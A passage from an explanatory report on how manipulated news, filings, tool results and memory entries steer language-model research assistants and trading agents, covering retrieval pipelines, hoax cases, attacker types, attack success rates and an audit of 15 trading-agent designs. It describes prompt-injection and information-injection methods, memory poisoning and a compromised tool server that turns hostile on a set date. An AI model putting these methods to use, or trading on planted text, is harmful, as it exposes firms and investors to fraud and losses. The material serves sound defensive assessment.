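# Language-model systems that make financial decisions: how manipulated inputs steer them and how firms test and assure them

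## How text becomes a trade, a rating or a recommendation

Banks, funds, brokers and private investors use language models to look up documents, score news, judge the risk of a loan and place trades. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then generates new text, one fragment at a time, based on the text that came before. Its output can depend on any material it receives, and in finance much of that material comes from outside the firm, such as news articles, company filings, social-media posts and the accounts a borrower submits with an application. Anyone who can write such material may be able to change what the system decides. People used false reports to commit fraud long before language models existed, but a false report may now affect a model's output without first convincing a person, and people may have less time to question it before the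 system acts.

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes the path from information to money as a chain. Information yields a forecast or other signal, a rule turns the signal into a position, the position becomes an order, and the order makes or loses money after costs. Zhu and Cai found real progress in the early steps, reading and prediction, but no public evidence that any general AI method delivers lasting profit after costs. The chain also matters for security, because a false sentence that enters at the first step goes through the same later steps as a true one.

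### Context and retrieval

A model's context is all the text it reads when it produces one answer. It includes the operator's instructions, descriptions of any tools the model may use, earlier messages, and documents fetched by the surrounding software. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that in the transformer, the design behind current models, every token can influence every other. A bank's instructions and a stranger's news story arrive as one sequence of tokens. Software can put labels around the story, but the labels are tokens too, and only the model's training determines how much they affect its answer.

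A model's context is also limited. According to Anthropic, every model recalls information less accurately as its context grows, though accuracy falls less in some models than in others. A firm with decades of filings and research notes therefore has to choose which material to give the model. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's context before the model answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the steps.

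First the software splits each document into passages of at most a few hundred tokens. This can separate a statement from its context. For example, a passage from a company filing may include the statement that revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter but no longer identify the company or the quarter. One remedy is to have a model write a short note explaining where the passage fits in the document, and to attach the note to the passage before indexing.

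An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software converts each question the same way and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. This works well for paraphrase, so the software will match a question about weak earnings to a passage about a profit warning. It works less well for exact strings such as a ticker or a bond's identification number, so most systems add a keyword ranking. The common one, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, gives rare words more weight, corrects for passage length and limits the credit for repeated words.

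The software now has two ranked lists to merge. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) describes this multi-stage arrangement as the one that current designs have converged on, and gives a simple way to merge the lists, which is to add the reciprocals of each passage's ranks. A passage that ranks first by keyword and fourth by vector scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which beats the score of 1 for a passage that ranks second in both lists. Working systems usually add a constant to each rank, which reduces the differences between scores. A second, slower model, the reranker, then scores the top passages against the question. In its own tests, Anthropic passed 150 candidates to the reranker and put the best 20 into the context with the question. With the explanatory notes, the keyword ranking and the reranker all in use, the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 fell from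 5.7% to 1.9%.

Larger contexts have not made this obsolete. Anthropic says a collection of up to about 200,000 tokens, or 500 pages, can go into the prompt whole. Some models now accept up to ten million tokens, but *ChunkRank* (2026) notes that cost rises with length, models use material in long contexts unevenly, and most models that firms host themselves still have small token limits.

Each of these steps scores passages for relevance. Unless the builder adds a separate check, none of them verifies whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a fabricated report about a company's debts can score highly for a question about those debts.

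### Agents, tools and memory

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and that can call tools, keep memory and take actions such as placing an order. The software assembles a context containing a goal and a list of tools. The model produces some reasoning and a structured request, for example for the last ten days' prices of a share. Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the output is an answer or an action. The model can only request a trade, and code that holds the broker's credentials executes it, so a firm can place a hard limit (a cap or stop in ordinary code, which the model cannot change) between the request and its execution.

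Memory extends the loop across days or months. The agent writes notes to a file or database outside the context, and the software loads them back later. A trading agent might read an article, record that a supplier looks unreliable, and read that note before its next decision. If the note is false, the agent still reads it as part of its own records, possibly without the article it came from.

Some designs split the work among several agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 15 academic trading schemes and describes the recent pattern as a team of analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents that pass text to one another. The trader agent may read only a summary of the original article, and that summary can leave out the wording that would have made a careful reader suspicious.

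Each connection between an agent and a tool used to need custom code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, is an open standard through which agents call data sources and tools published by others. Its *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from servers, which are programs that offer it tools and data. The host runs a separate client for each server connection. The client requests a list of tools, and the server replies with a name, a plain-language description and an input format for each, which the host makes available to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call and the server returns a result, often as text, which is added to the model's context. The model therefore reads descriptions and results that other people wrote. The documentation uses a weather service as its example, and a broker's server would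 work the same way, with a price quote or an order ticket in place of the temperature.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), the lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The protocol's specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but it prescribes no particular way of involving the user. Whether anyone sees an order before it goes out therefore depends on the application that the customer or the firm has chosen.

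### One headline, three systems

Suppose that a news site publishes the headline "Brackwater Foods recalls frozen meals after factory fault". The company is invented.

A sentiment tool turns the headline into a score. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system around such a tool and tested it with three models tuned for finance (FinBERT, FinGPT and FinLLaMA) and six general-purpose models. In their design, one step matches the headline to a share in the portfolio, and another scores the headline from −1 (wholly negative) to 1 (wholly positive). The recall headline might get −0.6. The system smooths the scores over time, combines them with a price forecast from a separate neural network, and decides whether to buy, hold or sell. Either step can fail. If the system doesn't match the headline to Brackwater, the company's score doesn't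 change, however bad the news. A person may monitor the system's returns, but nobody reads the headline before its score takes effect.

A research or risk assistant produces a judgement that a person reads before making a decision. For example, a credit analyst at a bank asks whether Brackwater can still repay its loan. The system retrieves the latest accounts, an old internal memo and the story about the recall, then writes two paragraphs concluding that the risk has risen and the loan belongs on the watch list. How much protection the analyst's review provides depends on whether they check the sources. If they open the cited article, they can see that it comes from an unfamiliar site. An analyst who reads only the two paragraphs is checking the reasoning, which may be sound even if the evidence is false. The same applies to assistants that draft client recommendations or propose ratings.

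A trading agent produces an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write the general form as a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is market data, including the day's prices, volume and technical indicators, and x is the text: news, social media, company fundamentals and perhaps an analyst's comment. The action is to buy, sell or hold, and the quantity is a number of shares. The last two outputs are the prices at which the position closes automatically, to take a gain or to cap a loss. The paper's reference agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap OpenAI model. The paper argues that a slower design would act after the news had lost its value. The recall story goes into x, and the output might be an instruction to sell 200 shares. If the agent has authority to trade, the order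 goes to the broker without anyone reviewing it. Robinhood and other brokers already let retail customers have outside agents trade in their accounts.

The assistant and the agent may use the same model. Zhu and Cai point out that using tools does not make a system autonomous unless someone has delegated authority to it. An assistant that can look up prices through a tool still leaves the decision with the analyst. If a firm gives the same assistant a tool that places orders, and permission to use it unprompted, the assistant can trade without the analyst checking first.

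### Emulex and the Associated Press

Two hoaxes moved markets well before any of these systems existed. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, sold short 3,000 borrowed shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company, at about $80 each, hoping to buy them back for less. The price instead rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. On the evening of 24 August he used an alias to email Internet Wire a press release that appeared to come from Emulex. It said that the chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate a profit as a loss, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating its accounts.

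The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000) gives the timing. Internet Wire issued the press release at 9:30 the next morning. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares traded and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the press release was false. The shares resumed trading later that day and closed at $105.75.

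The price recovered, but people who had sold near the bottom did not get their shares back. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16857* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million and Jakob's profit at just over $240,000. According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), he pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud and received a 44-month prison sentence.

The second case was faster. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, according to KQED, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The account had nearly two million followers. In three minutes the S&P 500 index lost $136.5 billion, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143.5 points,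 or 0.98%. Oil prices and Treasury yields also dipped. AP declared the message false at 1:12 p.m. (Associated Press, 2013). Prices recovered within minutes, and Newsday reported that all the major indexes ended the day higher. Some traders blamed automatic trading for the speed of the fall and rebound, which is plausible but was their impression rather than a measurement.

In both cases the false text came through a channel that people trusted, and checking a second source would have exposed it. Emulex could have denied the release by phone, and the tweet never appeared on AP's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted at the time. A trader may or may not spend the few minutes such a check takes. An agent that acts within seconds of reading will skip it unless its builder has made it wait. Newer models are not cautious enough on their own. When Wang and Saxena showed the Emulex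 release to gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, all three sold their whole position. An attacker today may not need a trusted channel either, since a post from an unknown account can reach an agent through the same feed as everything else.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

One of the two ways text can steer a model is prompt injection, which is text that gives the model instructions its operator did not intend. The injection is indirect when it arrives inside a document or tool result. As a harmless example, suppose Brackwater's press release contains an instruction for any AI assistant to end its summary with the name of a flower. If the analyst's summary ends with "tulip", the injection has worked.

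Information injection is false but ordinary-looking content, with no instructions in it, that a system accepts as evidence. If an article says Brackwater's staff canteen closes at three o'clock when it closes at two, an assistant that repeats the error has still done what its operator wanted, which was to read the article and report what was in it. A filter that looks for commands can catch the line about the flower but not the false closing time, because the false sentence has the same form as a true one. Only a check against the source or other evidence can tell them apart.

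To compare attacks, researchers use the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the decision differs from the decision without the attack. If an agent buys 50 shares on the clean input, and does something else in seven of ten runs with the planted text, the rate is 70%. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena compute it as

attack success rate = (1/R) × Σ 1[attacked decision in run r ≠ clean decision]

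where R is the number of runs, ten in their main tests, and the bracket counts 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it does not. They compare the action and the number of shares, and ignore small movements in the take-profit and stop-loss prices. Any change counts, in whichever direction, on the reasoning that an attacker who knows a change is coming can trade ahead of it. A high rate therefore does not establish that the attacker can choose between a purchase and a sale.

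The measure also needs a control. Wang and Saxena take the clean decision at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, but make the attacked runs at 0.1, so a little of the difference between the two could be noise. A tester who uses the formula should also run the clean input several times at the higher temperature and count how often the decision changes without an attack.

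## Listing the inputs and who can write to them

Assessors start by listing everything the model reads. This list describes the system's attack surface, meaning every point where an outsider's input can affect what the system does. The news feed is an obvious entry. Tool descriptions, the agent's own notes and the file recording how many shares it holds are easier to forget, but they also enter the context. For each input, the assessor records who can write to it, whether anything authenticates the source, which decision it feeds into, and whether the firm can undo the effect.

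People outside the company that delivers an input can often write to it too. A data vendor may pass on a story that a news site copied from a press release, and somebody at each stage could have changed the words. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore assigns each input one or more sources, which can be people, files, databases, tools or the agent itself. When a model summarises an article, the article's author still has some influence over the summary.

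The authentication entry should record exactly what somebody has checked. A login can prove that a message came from the vendor's server, and a digital signature can prove which organisation wrote it. Both provide provenance, verifiable evidence of where information came from, but neither proves that the message is true. Wang and Saxena showed models the Emulex and AP hoaxes, along with two later ones, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account. They concluded that checking only the source label would probably have let all four through.

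The assessor has to trace each input from the first system that reads it, through any summaries and saved notes, to the last system that uses it, to find out which decision it reaches. Whether the firm can undo the effect depends on where that path ends. A firm can delete a false passage from its document store and ask the question again. It can correct a recommendation until the client acts on it. Once an order has executed, the firm can only reverse the trade at the current price and pay trading costs a second time.

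Published attacks give some idea of where to look first. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogues 38 attacks from 43 publications and links them to eight entry points. It separates document intake from the cleaning and indexing that follow, because outsiders' material enters at intake and the later steps only process what has been accepted. Twelve of the 38 attacks start at intake. That count partly reflects what researchers chose to study, but where only staff can query the system, intake is also the step outsiders can reach most easily.

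Trading agents have further inputs. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into market intelligence, strategy, portfolio records and execution. The portfolio records include positions, cash and confirmations of completed orders, and an agent that reads a false position may sell shares it meant to keep. In another test, a compromised MCP server answered the agent's requests for prices and for posts from X and Reddit. The three sources agreed because the same attacker had written all of them. The inventory should therefore record how each input reaches the agent as well as where it comes from.

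### Attackers ranked by access

A member of the public has the least access and can only publish. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the question a forecasting system will answer but cannot see the model, its searches or its results. Such an attacker can still reach the system by publishing, because commercial news searches cover paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and little-known outlets as well as major publishers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) adds other channels: the attacker's own websites, content farms, imitation news wires and platforms where users post.

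Publishers and issuers control channels that readers trust. A company writes its own press releases and filings, and an editor can alter a story after publication. Both are identifiable and have legal duties, so investigators can trace a false statement from them more easily than an anonymous post.

A customer who submits documents doesn't have to compete for a place in search results, because the firm has asked for the material and will read it. A borrower's false accounts would normally affect only that borrower's loan, but the damage can spread if the system stores what it reads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, describes an attacker who submits a transaction with false information attached. The system indexes the information, and the agent later retrieves it as something it has learned.

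A data or tool supplier can send false content at every decision and choose when to start. The server in the tests by Yan and colleagues behaved normally until a preset date, so a check on the day of approval would have found nothing wrong.

An insider can change the instructions, settings and stored records. Some published attacks require this much access, even when their names suggest less. Yan and colleagues use "prompt injection" to mean reversing signals in the agent's own decision prompt. Their version of memory poisoning (planting false entries in the records an agent keeps between sessions) adds invented trades to the agent's position file. An assessor should list both as attacks by an insider, or by an intruder with an insider's access.

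The SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a former employee of the hedge fund Two Sigma, made unauthorised changes to trading models, causing the firm to trade in amounts it had not intended. It puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. Wu blamed any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma quant charged with fraud by federal prosecutors* (2025). The allegations were unproven when Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* appeared. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the firm initially kept its model code in a file that only engineers could update, but staff could freely change a database of parameters for some live models. A firm that restricts who can change an agent's code but lets anyone edit its prompt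 has a similar gap.

This order does not rank attackers by likelihood. Far more people can publish a web page than can edit a fund's prompts, and a stolen password can give a stranger an insider's access.

### What the attacker wants

Attackers with the same access can have different aims, and a test for one aim may miss another. Many want to push a decision one way, for example to make a fund sell a share that they have sold short. Information injection is enough for this, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls such attacks "judgment manipulation". Attackers may also not know exactly what question the system will be asked. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a known question from attacks on a family of future questions about one company or topic. An outsider cannot see what a fund's analysts will type, but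 can guess that somebody will ask about a company's debts after a profit warning.

Other attackers want to make the output unusable. Zhang and Stadie tried this by publishing two false articles with opposite conclusions, expecting an uncertain forecast. The forecaster instead gave a confident one, in a direction the attacker no longer controlled. A user would have had no obvious sign of trouble, so a tester who only looks for refusals and uncertain answers would miss the damage.

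Causing unsuitable advice is a separate aim because the advice may contain no factual error. A promoter might want an adviser's assistant to recommend a risky product to a retired client who needs steady income. Every statement about the product could be true, and its price could stay the same. The tester has to compare the recommendation with the client's circumstances to detect the problem.

Some attackers want to take money, either by changing the payee on a transfer or by trading against the agent. Wang and Saxena describe how trading against an agent could work with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price by a set date. If few people trade a contract, an attacker who has learned the agent's rules could publish something that triggers an order and then take the other side of the trade. Wang and Saxena base this on how such markets work; they did not attack an options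 agent.

### A fund with $50 million

A hypothetical fund holds $50 million in listed shares and has no borrowing. Its research assistant answers analysts' questions from news, filings, documents that companies send in, and its own saved answers. For each question it retrieves five passages, the same number that Zhang and Stadie's simplest forecasters read. A false article that supplies one passage makes up a fifth of the evidence, and three such articles would make up most of it.

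The fund also has an order agent, which reads news, social media, prices and the assistant's saved answers, and sends orders to a broker without human approval. Each order has a hard limit of $1 million, or 2% of the fund. There is no daily limit on the number of orders, so fifty full-sized orders could turn over the whole portfolio in a day.

| Input | Who can write to it | What authenticates the source | Decision it reaches | Can the fund undo the effect? |
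|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and web articles | Anyone whose page or press release the search collects | The outlet's name at most | Research answers and orders | Answers yes, executed orders no |
| Social-media posts | Anyone with an account | The account name | Orders | No |
| Company filings | The issuer | The regulator's website | Research answers | Yes, until someone trades |
| Documents from companies seeking investment | The company, or someone posing as it | An email address | Research answers | Yes, until someone trades |
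| Prices | The data supplier | The supplier's login | Orders | No |
| Tool descriptions and results | The operator of each server | The connection, not the content | Research answers and orders | Answers yes, executed orders no |
| Positions and cash | The broker, and staff who can edit the fund's copy | The broker's login, nothing for the copy | Size of orders | No |
| The assistant's saved answers | The assistant, using anything it has read | Nothing | Later answers and orders | Answers yes, executed orders no |
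| The order agent's notes | The agent, using anything it has read | Nothing | Later orders | Notes yes, executed orders no |
| Prompts and settings | Staff with access | A staff login | Every decision | Settings yes, executed orders no |

News and social media should come first in testing, because strangers can write to them and the order agent can act on them without anyone checking. The agent's notes should follow soon after, although they look like an internal record. *MemLineage* (2026) allows for memory entries from the user, the agent, and any other agent or tool with permission to write. In this fund, a stranger's article can also influence a note that the agent writes. Filings and company documents reach the order agent too, but only through the assistant's saved answers. If the fund stopped the agent from reading those answers, company documents could affect an order only through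 an analyst.

### FARSIGHT and the 15 trading designs

Wang and Saxena built FARSIGHT, a framework for rating trading agents, to find out whether published designs protect these inputs. The framework, described in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, groups threats into three surfaces.

S1 covers attacks on market information, such as a forged headline or a delayed data feed. S2 covers attacks on the agent itself, with separate ratings for prompt injection (S2.1), misuse of tools (S2.2) and manipulation of memory (S2.3). S3 covers an agent that an attacker has already compromised and that harms others through its trades or messages that other agents trust. In the example fund, the news feed belongs to S1 and the order agent's notes to S2.3. A stranger with a website and a hacker inside a news agency both fall under S1 despite their different access, so the surfaces do not replace the ranking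 by access.

The search for designs covered papers from 2023 to 2026 and found 127 candidates. Two reviewers excluded 87 after reading titles and abstracts. Of the remaining 40, they dropped 25 that were surveys, benchmarks or other studies without a system that makes decisions at least partly on its own. All 15 remaining designs read price history, and 14 read news.

Each design received five ratings for security and four for robustness in a market crash, the latter covering early warning, fast reaction, limiting losses and recovery. The raters looked for specific features in each paper, and fixed rules turned the features into no, partial or full credit. For full credit on S1, a design had to record where its information came from and require at least two independent sources to confirm a market-moving signal before trading. No design did both. Eight earned partial credit and seven earned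 none. Six of the eight earned it by combining several analyses through voting, debate or similar means, which helps when one analysis is wrong but helps less when all of them rely on the same false article.

No design earned full credit for robustness, and designs received no credit in 39 of the 60 robustness ratings. In security, designs received full credit in nine of 75 ratings, each time because the design lacked the feature an attacker would use. For example, an agent gets full credit for memory security (S2) only by having no long-term memory, so a well-defended memory and a barely defended one can both be rated partial.

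Two people rated every design separately and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings, so the method gives fairly consistent results. The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so a rating of no credit means the raters found no evidence of a control. The designs' own evidence comes from backtests, simulations and case studies without real money. Twelve of the 15 papers used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old. TradingAgents, the most popular of the designs, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, but switching to a newer model does not add controls that are missing outside the model.

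### What the code contained

Seven of the 15 designs have official code releases. Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check each release three times against the same list of features and cite the relevant lines of code. A separate script searched for order functions, risk limits and similar patterns, but nobody ran the programs.

None of the seven releases could send an order to a broker, and none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. Two, ContestTrade and FinRobot, ran code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it from the rest of the machine. Since the model also reads news, a malicious article might lead it to write harmful code as well as make a bad trade. Four releases saved memory or retrieval data without checking it. In TradingAgents, text written by the model could imitate the marker that separates entries in the decision log and so create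 a false record of a past decision.

Some protections described in the papers were missing or inactive in the released versions. The release of QuantAgent, a design for fast trading, contained neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. The released prompt for FinMem, which relies heavily on memory, had the cautious trading mode switched off.

The ratings from code and paper agreed in 39 of 63 cases (62%). The code scored better in 21 cases and worse in three, all for QuantAgent. Ten of the 21 improvements came from the code having no way to place an order, a protection that disappears when a firm connects the program to a broker. If features that are only partly present count as absent, agreement falls to 31 of 63. Claude had seen the paper ratings before it inspected the code, which may have biased its judgements towards them and inflated the agreement.

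A firm that adopts one of these designs therefore has to inspect the version it will run, along with the broker connection and any limits its own engineers have added. It cannot rely on the paper or on an audit of an earlier release.

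## How these weaknesses differ from ordinary software flaws

Banks have procedures for software flaws. Engineers reproduce the flaw, repair it, test again and warn other users of the same program. This works for SQL injection, one of the oldest and best-understood attacks on websites, and for some of the inputs in the example fund's inventory. But when the input is a false headline, there may be no software flaw to repair.

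SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a bank's website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a query between quotation marks. A customer called O'Brien breaks the query by accident, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and reads the remaining letters as a command. An attacker can type an apostrophe on purpose and put a working command after it.

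### SQL injection and planted text compared

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. It had once thought prompt injection might become "the SQL injection of the future", as Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports. David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database has commands it executes and values it stores, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), however, trace both attacks to a lack of separation between instructions and input in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) places prompt injection alongside the classical injection flaws in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.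 The disagreement is mostly about how to repair the flaw. Vulnerability to false reports has a different cause, because the system reads them as evidence, as its builder intended.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the query first and supplies the customer's text separately, so the database can only treat the text as a value. A customer named O'Brien can reach his account, while an attacker's command is treated as a surname and matches no record. This works because SQL has a grammar that software can enforce. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that natural language has no such grammar. Developers can train a model to prefer its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data or filter suspicious phrases, and each of these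 can lower the success rate of attacks. But as Schneier and Raghavan observe in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), blocking particular techniques does not block the whole class of attacks.

Planted instructions are less reliable than a SQL injection, which, once it works, will normally work every time until somebody changes the software. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that manipulated ChatGPT in half of the tests. Attackers can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some of the targets were probably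 much harder than others. Wang and Saxena also cite successful indirect injections against GPT-5-class and Gemini 3 models.

One failed attack therefore proves little. If a tester repeats an attack 30 times without success, its true success rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence), and a different wording might succeed more often. Random variation does not explain the successful attacks in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, though, because the decision never changed when Wang and Saxena ran clean inputs 150 times at the same temperature as their attacks.

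Severity scores fit poorly. Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. One part of the score covers how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. In version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can reach over a network, with no special conditions, no login and no action by a user, gets the maximum for that part:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

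*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores prompt injection by matching each step of an attack to a published flaw and using that flaw's values. This produces a ranking, but the formula doesn't account for an attack that works in only one run out of twenty, or for the size of the trade an agent can make. *From Description to Score* (2025) explains that CVSS focuses on intrinsic severity and omits the risk in a particular setting. The fund's research assistant and order agent could both score 3.89 for the same false headline, although only the order agent can trade on it without human involvement. Scores for conventional flaws are imperfect too. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four scoring systems and found that they conflict.

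A database administrator can look for attacks by searching a surname field for fragments of SQL. David C expects much less from searching prompts for forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries and their failed calls may reveal them. But a false report may produce no failed calls. The fund's log would then contain an ordinary article, a sensible reason for selling and an order within the limit.

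Disclosure normally begins with a private report to the supplier and ends with a repair and a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. This can work for AI products, as it did for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack that used an email to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. But McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, complains that people still record most prompt injections as exact strings, which makes it hard to recognise the same attack in different words. He would instead record the attack's components, such as the document that carries the instruction, the route into the model and the effect the attacker wants. When a headline misleads agents from a dozen builders, there is also no single supplier to notify, and publishing the exact wording could give other people a working attack.

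### Can a model separate instructions from data?

The case for treating prompt injection as a lasting risk has three premises:

1. The operator's instructions and outsiders' text pass through the same computation.
2. Nothing in that computation enforces a rule about which text may give orders.
3. Decisions to call a tool, refuse a request or save a memory come out of that computation.

If all three hold, outside text can affect those decisions, and training cannot guarantee that it never will. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. They imagine an observer who sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely, then

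lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.9, even the best observer is wrong 5% of the time. The word "sell" starts with the same vector in the operator's instructions and in a stranger's post, so the sets overlap at the first step. For later steps, where the surrounding words have altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

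The theorem rules out perfect prevention, but a defense could still keep the success rate of attacks very low. It also covers only manipulation through a text's form, such as an unusual encoding or a meaningless string added at the end. The security property in the theorem allows a decision to depend on what the text means, so an agent that sells because of a plausible false headline does not violate it.

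Builders can weaken the second premise. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, which marks the token as data from the start. This lowered attack success rates in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models without special safety training. However, the paper covers only single exchanges, whereas a trading agent reads tool results over many turns. The model also still has to learn how to use the marker, so the design makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that the model will keep data separate from instructions.

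The third premise fails if ordinary code outside the model decides whether an order may go to the broker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends this approach, treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program. David C gives similar advice. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone who lacks the model's authority can get the model to misuse it. He likes a rule that reduces a model's privileges to those of any person whose text it reads. The fund's order agent would then lose the right to trade as soon as it read a public post. The Record reports that the rule's originator admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

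Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve the whole problem, because agents have to follow some instructions they find while working, such as a tool's documentation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that websites still needed logins and access controls after parameterised queries became standard, and that agents will likewise need rules about who may authorise what.

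Schneier and Raghavan say nobody knows whether a model can be immune to prompt injection while commands and outside text share one channel. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". An assessor should plan for planted instructions to succeed some of the time, although the theorem doesn't quite prove that immunity is impossible.

### Can a filter recognise a false report?

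A model that ignored every planted instruction could still act on a false headline. Wang and Saxena tested both kinds of text on a trading agent running GPT-4o-mini. The planted instructions changed 14% of its decisions, and the false information changed 62%. Five of the strongest false-information attacks still changed 45% of decisions by GPT-5, a later reasoning model.

A filter in front of the model is the obvious response. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter which sees only the text cannot solve the problem:

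1. Such a filter must give the same verdict to any two items with the same textual features.
2. A false report and a true one can share every feature, including vocabulary, layout and named sources.
3. Whether a report is true depends on events outside the text.

A filter strict enough to stop a false report must also stop a true one with the same wording. If Emulex's chief executive really had resigned, the company could have issued the false press release word for word.

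The distance from the previous argument also gives a limit here. Let TV now measure how far apart false and genuine reports lie in the features that the filter can see. For any such filter,

share of false reports blocked − false-positive rate ≤ TV

where the false-positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that a defence wrongly blocks or discounts. If the distance is 0.1, a filter that blocks 60% of false reports must block at least 50% of genuine ones. Rarity makes matters worse. Suppose one headline in 1,000 is false, and a much better filter catches 90% of false headlines while blocking only 5% of genuine ones. About 50 of every 51 headlines it blocks will be genuine.

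The second premise is the most questionable. Many forgeries are clumsy, and a filter can catch a misspelt company name or an impossible date. But a careful attacker can copy the form of a real report, and the cues that make a false report effective also appear in real breaking news. A filter built on a language model may also use facts from outside the text, such as that the named chief executive left years ago. The argument doesn't cover such facts, and they won't help with an event that supposedly happened this morning. Testing is needed to show how often models recognise fabricated articles in practice.

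OpenAI's researchers similarly find that effective prompt injections increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and that spotting an injection becomes as hard as spotting a lie.

Wang and Saxena limit their conclusion to filters that judge a single item by its text. It does not cover defences that use provenance, corroboration or the system's own market data, each of which can distinguish between reports that look identical.

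Checking a message's source would expose a press release that did not come from the company it names, but not a false message sent from a hijacked account such as AP's. Checking the claim against a second source helps when that source has its own access to the facts.

Market data can contradict a false claim about prices, but it can't disprove a false report that an executive has been arrested. In Wang and Saxena's tests, GPT-4o ignored made-up panels of trading indicators, apparently because the real figures were also in its context, though the panels changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions. Invented news changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions. Prices may even appear to confirm false news. An agent that checked Emulex's share price at 10:25 on the morning of the false press release would have seen it collapsing because other people had believed the release.

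### What finance adds

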